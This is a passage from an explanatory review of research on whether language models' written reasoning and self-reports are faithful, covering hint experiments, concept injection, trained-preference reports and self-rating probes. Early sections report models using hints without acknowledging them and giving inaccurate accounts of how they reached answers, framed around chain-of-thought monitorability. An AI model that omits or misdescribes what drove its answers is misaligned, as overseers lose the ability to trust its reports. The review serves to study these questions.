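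DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, acknowledged 39% of the hints in Chen and colleagues' experiment and 74.8% in Young's later study. Young lists three likely reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The higher average in Young's study is therefore not evidence that models have become more faithful since the earlier experiment.

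Some models may have failed to mention a hint because it didn't affect their answer. Young ran each version of a question only once, and a model can change its answer by chance. Reordering the options produced 186 switches to the target answer. If chance produced as many of the 650 switches that followed the hint about an earlier conversation, there was no influence to acknowledge in those cases, and the acknowledgement rate for the rest could be as high as 50% instead of 35.5%.

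How often a model acknowledges an influence also depends on the kind of influence. Young describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. All the hints in Young's own study pointed to wrong answers, so the models tested there might acknowledge correct hints less often. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that the placement and form of a cue also matter.

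A person who reads only the final answer learns even less about the hints. In a rougher keyword analysis, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and never in its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same divergence. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply of little more than a letter leaves out everything else as well as the hint. This weakens Young's conclusion that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement.

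Readers have no easy way to compare how faithfully the leading commercial models explain their decisions. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but test in different ways, and Google DeepMind does not report such tests systematically in its safety reports. Mayne and colleagues have independently tested 18 leading models, which shows that models from different developers can be compared using the same tests.

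### When an omission is misleading

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might make a model examine option C more closely and produce an argument that leads it to choose C. The reasoning would then leave out the hint but include a real cause of the answer, so it would be incomplete rather than false. The shopper who found the last pair softest gave the same kind of explanation.

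Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning. Young describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes and observed whether the answers changed. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. A model can do well on this test and still do badly on a hint test, which checks whether the model mentions a hint it used, or the reverse. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its results on others.

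Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A student who wants to learn why C is correct needs a good argument and may not care about the hint. An examiner checking whether the model solved the problem or copied the answer needs to know about the hint, because even a perfect argument for C could mislead her.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Hint tests reveal one influence on an answer but not the process that produced it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of that process in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Some of the model's components estimated the approximate sum. Others worked out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

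When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but it doesn't describe well what the researchers had observed inside the model. The model had learned how to explain addition from texts written by people, but it had developed its own way of adding during training.

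The model's explanation fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory closely. It is the explanation any observer would have guessed, and the model produced it after answering, with no written intermediate steps to refer to. If the model had written out the carrying before giving the sum, that text might have been part of the calculation.

The researchers traced the computation in a simplified substitute for the model's internal processing, so they may have missed parts of it, such as a calculation like the one taught in school, though nothing in the analysis suggested one. The example shows that a model can misdescribe how it adds, but it doesn't show how often models misdescribe their reasoning in general.

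### Reporting trained preferences

Models can describe some of their decisions more accurately. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. One character was always choosing between condos, for instance, and another between refrigerators. The options in each kind of choice differed in five attributes, such as a condo's ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight w between −100 and +100, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

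score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here x₁ to x₅ are the values of the attributes on a common scale. Suppose a character gives natural light a weight of +80 and quiet a weight of −40, and two condos differ only in these attributes. The first scores 0.9 for light and 0.8 for quiet, so it gets 72 − 32 = 40 points. The second scores 0.5 for light and 0.1 for quiet, so it gets 20 − 4 = 16 points. The character therefore chooses the first condo, although it is quieter than she would like.

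The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character but never showed them the weights. The models then made new choices, which the researchers used to estimate the weights the models were actually using. The estimated weights correlated .84 and .87 with the intended ones, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

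| Correlation with the weights the model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports before any training (base model) | .10 | −.01 |
| Reports after training on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| Reports after further training on correct reports about other characters | .74 | .75 |

Weights like these are an unusually good standard for checking an explanation. Because they are random, a model can't guess them from what people generally like, as the base models' reports confirm. Because they are numbers, researchers can measure how close a report comes instead of only noting whether it mentions a cause. The models also reported the weights without seeing their own choices, so they couldn't infer them the way a person might think "I always pick the bright flat, so I must like light". The weights used for checking are still estimated from 50 choices per character, so some of the remaining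 disagreement will be noise. The highest correlation researchers have found between people's reported and actual weights is about .80.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models were introspecting. Training the models on the choices may also have taught them to describe the preferences behind those choices. For example, they might have learned "Macbeth likes low ceilings" as a fact about Macbeth and used it both to pick his condo and to answer questions about him. The reports would then be accurate because they relied on the same fact as the choices, without the models examining how they decide.

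The base models are also a weak substitute for an observer. Their results show that common sense is not enough to estimate the weights, but they were not trained on the 5,000 choices. A fairer comparison would be a different model that was trained on the same choices and then estimated the weights. If its estimates were as accurate as the self-reports, that accuracy would not require privileged access.

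Training on correct reports also helped the models describe preferences that nobody had trained into them, such as how they would choose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean. The correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for the smaller model. But these preferences come from the models' general beliefs about such characters, so another model could probably guess many of them. The improvement makes the reports more useful, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the results with random weights.

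Plunkett and colleagues point out that they asked each model directly about five named attributes, whereas hint experiments measure whether a model mentions an influence without being asked. A model could accurately report an influence when questioned and still leave it out of its written reasoning. To find out whether a report depends on the process that makes the decision, researchers would have to change that process inside the model and see whether the report changes too. This approach is related to concept injection, which adds a known activation pattern to a model's internal processing.

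## Language models' reports of their internal states

A language model that writes "I feel uneasy about this request" may have no such state, or may have one but be unable to detect it. It may only be imitating people, as the small OLMo 2 model did when it wrote about jogging in the park, and it can answer further questions by imitation too.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its writing process. Its account listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini has no means of doing. They think Gemini was most likely imitating human writers. They propose that a self-report is introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state and is connected to that state by a causal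 process.

Another of Comșa and Shanahan's examples meets this requirement. It concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words and that the model cannot access directly. When they set the temperature low and asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate it, the model answered that it was relatively low and gave as its reason that its responses had been consistent and focused. The temperature had affected the text, which in turn had affected the estimate.

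When a model infers its state from its own output, anyone else could read the same text and reach the same conclusion. According to Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues objected to Comșa and Shanahan's definition for this reason. Song and colleagues require the model's method to be more reliable than any method available to an outsider with the same or less computation. Lindsey also excludes states inferred from output, and he requires the model to register the state internally before putting it into words. A model that researchers push towards the word "love" may not meet this requirement when it is asked what it is thinking about, because it may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then produce the word it was pushed towards.

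### Injecting a known concept

Researchers can test whether an internal state causes a model's report of it by creating the state themselves, much as Nisbett and Wilson supplied the causes of people's decisions. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, does this with a method he calls concept injection. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of stages, called layers. To find the pattern for bread, Lindsey recorded a layer's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words.

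Suppose a layer had only three activations, though real layers have thousands. If they are 3, 1 and 4 for "bread" and average 1, 1 and 3 for other words, the pattern for "bread" is the difference: 2, 0 and 1. Injecting it at strength 2 adds 4, 0 and 2 to the layer's activations while the model works on something else.

Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in only some trials. Lindsey then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey repeated this with 50 words and used another model to judge the answers. To succeed, an answer had to be coherent, name the right concept, and report an injected thought before mentioning that concept.

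Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected thought in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and it never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. A report from this model is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a denial is weak evidence against one. If there were 100 trials of each kind and all its failures were denials, 80 of its 180 denials would come from trials with an injection, so a denial would lower the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

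Success depended heavily on where and how strongly Lindsey injected the pattern. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, while very strong ones made the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Opus 4.1 noticed abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" most often. Lindsey chose the best settings after trying many, so the 20% success rate is probably somewhat inflated.

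Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1, and the other Claude models did worse. Among the others, more capable models were not consistently better. Versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests sometimes gave many false alarms. Models trained only to predict text, and not further trained as assistants, reported injections no better than chance.

### Why the report has to come before the word

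An injected pattern for amphitheatres makes a model more likely to write "amphitheaters", even in a sentence about something else. Once the model has written the word, it can identify from the text that the word is out of place, as any reader could. In one trial, which Lindsey did not count as a success, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then remarked that this was odd and correctly reported an injection.

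When the model reports an injected thought at the start of its answer, it has read the same text as in a trial without an injection and has not yet written anything that could reveal the injection. A difference in its activations must therefore have caused the report. Naming the concept afterwards is less impressive, because the injection makes the model more likely to write that word anyway.

The results also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, Opus 4.1 answered yes in 20% of trials with no injection and 42% of trials with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers under injection suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

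### Disowning a word

In another of Lindsey's experiments, he injected an unrelated word while a model read a sentence. All the models did better than chance both at naming a word related to the injected one when asked what they were thinking about and at repeating the sentence correctly. This makes it unlikely that they had mistaken the injected word for part of the text.

Lindsey also showed Opus 4.1 a sentence unrelated to bread, asked what word came to mind, and replaced its answer with "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the pattern for bread while the model was reading the sentence, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the pattern for a different word, or injecting bread after the answer, did not have this effect. The model was apparently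 comparing the word with a record of what it had been about to say.

So Lindsey could sometimes make the model defend a word it had not chosen, as Johansson and colleagues had done with people and photographs. This effect was strongest when the injection was made at a layer just over halfway through the model. Injection worked best at other layers in the other experiments, so these abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

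Lindsey then tested whether models could influence their own activations. He asked them to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about aquariums. The activation pattern for aquariums was stronger when he told them to think about aquariums, but it usually stayed above its normal level even when he told them not to. This shows that instructions can change a model's internal state, but that could happen even if the model were unable to report the state.

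### Other reasons for saying yes

An injection might make a model agree with anything, including the suggestion that someone has injected a thought. Lindsey checked this by asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found that it did not answer yes more often. He also considered whether the model claims to detect a thought as an excuse to talk about the concept. When he told it that it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

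Results for other models are less clear. Victor Godet found that injection pushed Mistral-22B towards answering yes by a similar amount when the question was whether 1 + 1 = 3 (described in Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*). Godet later found that a model could still detect injections better than chance in a task that didn't involve answering yes or no.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 concepts and two large models that anyone can download:

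| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injected thought, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

These percentages leave out incoherent answers, and 30 trials with no false alarms don't rule out a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen whether someone had injected a thought into another model. At many layers, it answered yes about the other model as often as about itself, so its answers at those layers aren't evidence of introspection.

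At other layers, Qwen said yes more often about itself but still gave some absurd answers. In one setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of those answers, which Lederman and Mahowald take as evidence of a real ability. The size of that ability is uncertain, because they have once changed their interpretation of the question about another model.

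When Qwen detected an injection but named a specific wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8% of the time. Its other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things rather than anything related to the injected concept. Qwen named correct concepts later in its answers than wrong ones. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it detected the injection about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers.

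They conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. On this account, a model names it correctly mainly because the injection keeps pushing its words toward the right answer as it writes. If the model answers too early, it gives a default guess, much as people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments gave a plausible reason when they didn't know the real one.

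### How a model detects an injection

Macar, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects injected patterns. They injected the patterns at layer 37 of 62. In the layers just after that, very many components became more active, each responding to changes in a particular direction. These components weakened others, mostly from layer 45 onwards, that normally push the model towards answering no. Once these later components were weak enough, the model could report a thought.

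The researchers tested this account by changing the later components directly. In trials with an injection, restoring 200 of the components that push towards "no" to their normal activity reduced how often the model reported an injection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the components' weakened activity into trials without an injection made the model report one up to 25.1% of the time. Restoring the components had a much smaller effect on how often the model could name the concept when the researchers made it begin its answer by saying that it had detected a thought. That rate fell from 57.7% to 46.2%. The smaller drop supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting an injection and naming its content are separate abilities.

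The results also count against the simplest yes-bias explanation. If a pattern led to a report only because it pushed the model towards saying yes, the opposite pattern would push it towards saying no. Macar and colleagues subtracted one concept's pattern from another's and injected the difference in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection for both directions.

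Training as an assistant changes these reports considerably:

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported one when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to predict text | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Finished assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The first version says yes about equally often in trials with and without an injection, so its answers don't indicate whether there was one. The finished assistant rarely says yes, but its yes answers are trustworthy. Macar and colleagues produced the third version by removing a pattern of activations that makes models refuse requests. This also seems to have removed a tendency to deny inner states. If half of the trials have an injection, a yes from this version raises the probability of an injection from 50% to about 90%, and a no lowers it to 28%. A no from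 the finished assistant lowers it only to 47%.

Macar and colleagues examined saved versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, to find out which part of training matters. After training to imitate example answers, the model still gave more false alarms than correct reports. It first distinguished the two kinds of trial after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. When the researchers repeated this step with 5,000 pairs, correct reports exceeded false alarms by 14.4 percentage points. When they shuffled the labels "better" and "worse", the difference disappeared. Training only on the better answers did not work either, so the contrast between answers seems important. The researchers do not know why, as the pairs were ordinary training data covering several subjects.

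### A sense of injection or of abnormality

Injections were the only abnormal events in Lindsey's experiment, so a model that could only tell that something was abnormal would do as well as one that could detect injections in particular. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, therefore added trials without injections in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

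When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could choose only between "injected thought" and "nothing", they often classified prompts with manipulated text as injected thoughts. That alone is weak evidence, since neither option fitted. When Singh and colleagues added manipulation of the text as a third option, the models still did not distinguish it from thought injection. Llama mostly chose injection, and Qwen strongly preferred to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed the three-option version.

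A model could have recognised the manipulated prompts just by reading them, so its failure may mean that it did not understand the choice, rather than that injections and strange prompts affect it in the same way. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models cannot introspect. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders cannot access those models' activations.

Lindsey also suggests that a mechanism for detecting anomalies could explain his results, and Macar and colleagues describe the mechanism they found that way. The disagreement is largely about whether such a mechanism would count as introspection. Singh and colleagues give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever their overall size exceeds a limit. Its message is accurate, and the activations cause it, so it meets Comșa and Shanahan's requirement. Singh and colleagues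 argue that introspection in a stronger sense also requires the system to represent its own state as a state, and that accurate answers alone can't establish this.

Some other experiments do not even show that a model has private information. Ji-An Li and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to Llama 3.1 8B's activations, showed the model some of the sorted examples, and found that it could sort new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did at least as well using only basic numerical codes for the words in each sentence. When this second team sorted the sentences by an arbitrary pattern unrelated to their meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always choosing the larger group.

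### States that models can put into words

An internal state can affect what a model writes even when the model doesn't report that state. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean" into a model, one answer was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Information about an injection can also be present inside a model and disappear before it answers. Lederman and Mahowald translated the activations at each layer into the answer they would produce if processing stopped there. In trials where the models denied detecting anything, the probability of yes relative to no in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as it was without an injection. The late layers then suppressed this difference. Macar and colleagues describe a similar result by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who raised detection in a Qwen model from 0.3% to 39.9% by adding accurate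 information about introspection to the prompt.

States that are close to a word may be easier to report than others. Macar and colleagues measured how "verbalizable" each injected concept was by calculating how strongly its pattern alone would push the model towards the matching word. More verbalizable concepts tended to lie further along the direction that separated concepts the model often detected from those it often missed (a rank correlation of .61). But the researchers ruled out closeness to a word as an explanation of detection itself. They also tested only concepts that have names. States without names, such as the method a model uses to add two numbers, might be much harder for it to report.

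Macar and colleagues also trained Gemma to report injected concepts more often. They did this by adding one fixed pattern to its activations, which they had tuned on 8,000 examples of correct answers about injections. This raised the detection rate for 100 new concepts by about 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. They think the pattern mainly strengthened an existing ability, partly because it also helped when they injected the concept at a later layer than the pattern. Singh and colleagues warn that such training may instead give a model a mechanism for that one task. Either way, the result doesn't show that the training would make the model better at reporting its doubts or its reasons for an answer.

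### Asking a model for a number

Injected thoughts are artificial, and people more often want to know about states that arise in ordinary conversations. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) studied such states in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. After each of its replies, the researchers asked how happy it was "right now, from 0 to 9", and separately how interested, focused and impulsive it was. They then deleted each question and answer to keep them from influencing the rest of the conversation.

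They compared the ratings with probes, which measure a model's activations along a particular direction. To build the probe for happiness, they told a model to answer neutral questions happily or sadly and calculated the difference between its activations in the two cases. They checked the probes by pushing the models' activations along each probe's direction. A judge shown two replies to the same message identified the one from the "happier" setting, or its equivalent for the other states, in 63% to 97% of cases.

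Over the ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose, while the probes for the same states fell. Martorell and Bianchi also calculated how much higher a rating tended to be when the probe was one standard deviation higher, allowing for changes over the conversation. The ranges cover the averages for the four states:

| When the researchers read the probe | Difference in rating, in standard deviations |
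|---|---|
| During the reply before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| At the start of the reply to the user's next ordinary message | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| At the start of the answer to the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |

The ratings were related mainly to the model's state after the question, which the question itself had changed. The question typically shifted the probe's reading by about three standard deviations compared with an ordinary message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much, so being asked to rate anything seems to have this effect. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how a long conversation has affected a model. Even their relation to the state after the question may be partly circular, because the probe may pick up the rating that the model is about to give.

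The ratings depend to some extent on the model's activations. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations towards a state, the rating for that state rose significantly in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. In two of the models, they also tested 20 random patterns of the same size. Only four of the eight effects in those models were larger than all the random ones.

A rating needs more than this causal link to be a good measure. A rating of happiness should also follow the happiness probe more closely than the interest probe. A rating followed its own probe most closely in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and with four probes, chance would give about 8. The ratings were somewhat more specific than this count suggests, since on average they favoured their own probe more than they did in a test with shuffled labels. But Llama 8B's rating of its happiness followed the interest probe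 far more closely than the happiness probe.

The models' ratings of themselves were also related to their ratings of how the user seemed, nearly as strongly as to those of how "the assistant" seemed. The self-ratings and user ratings could both reflect the general mood of the conversation. The larger models distinguished themselves from the user better, but their self-ratings did not follow their state before the question any more closely.

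All eight models are small compared with leading commercial ones. Martorell and Bianchi used only one wording for each state and did not let the models reason before answering. The probes may also measure the mood a model expresses rather than a state it does not express. Yet a rating that does not match even the mood of the model's last reply is a poor guide to its condition. Anthropic uses numeric self-ratings in its welfare assessments of much larger models. According to Martorell and Bianchi, Anthropic has compared such ratings with emotion probes and found at most moderate correlations, but it took the probe readings only after asking for the ratings.
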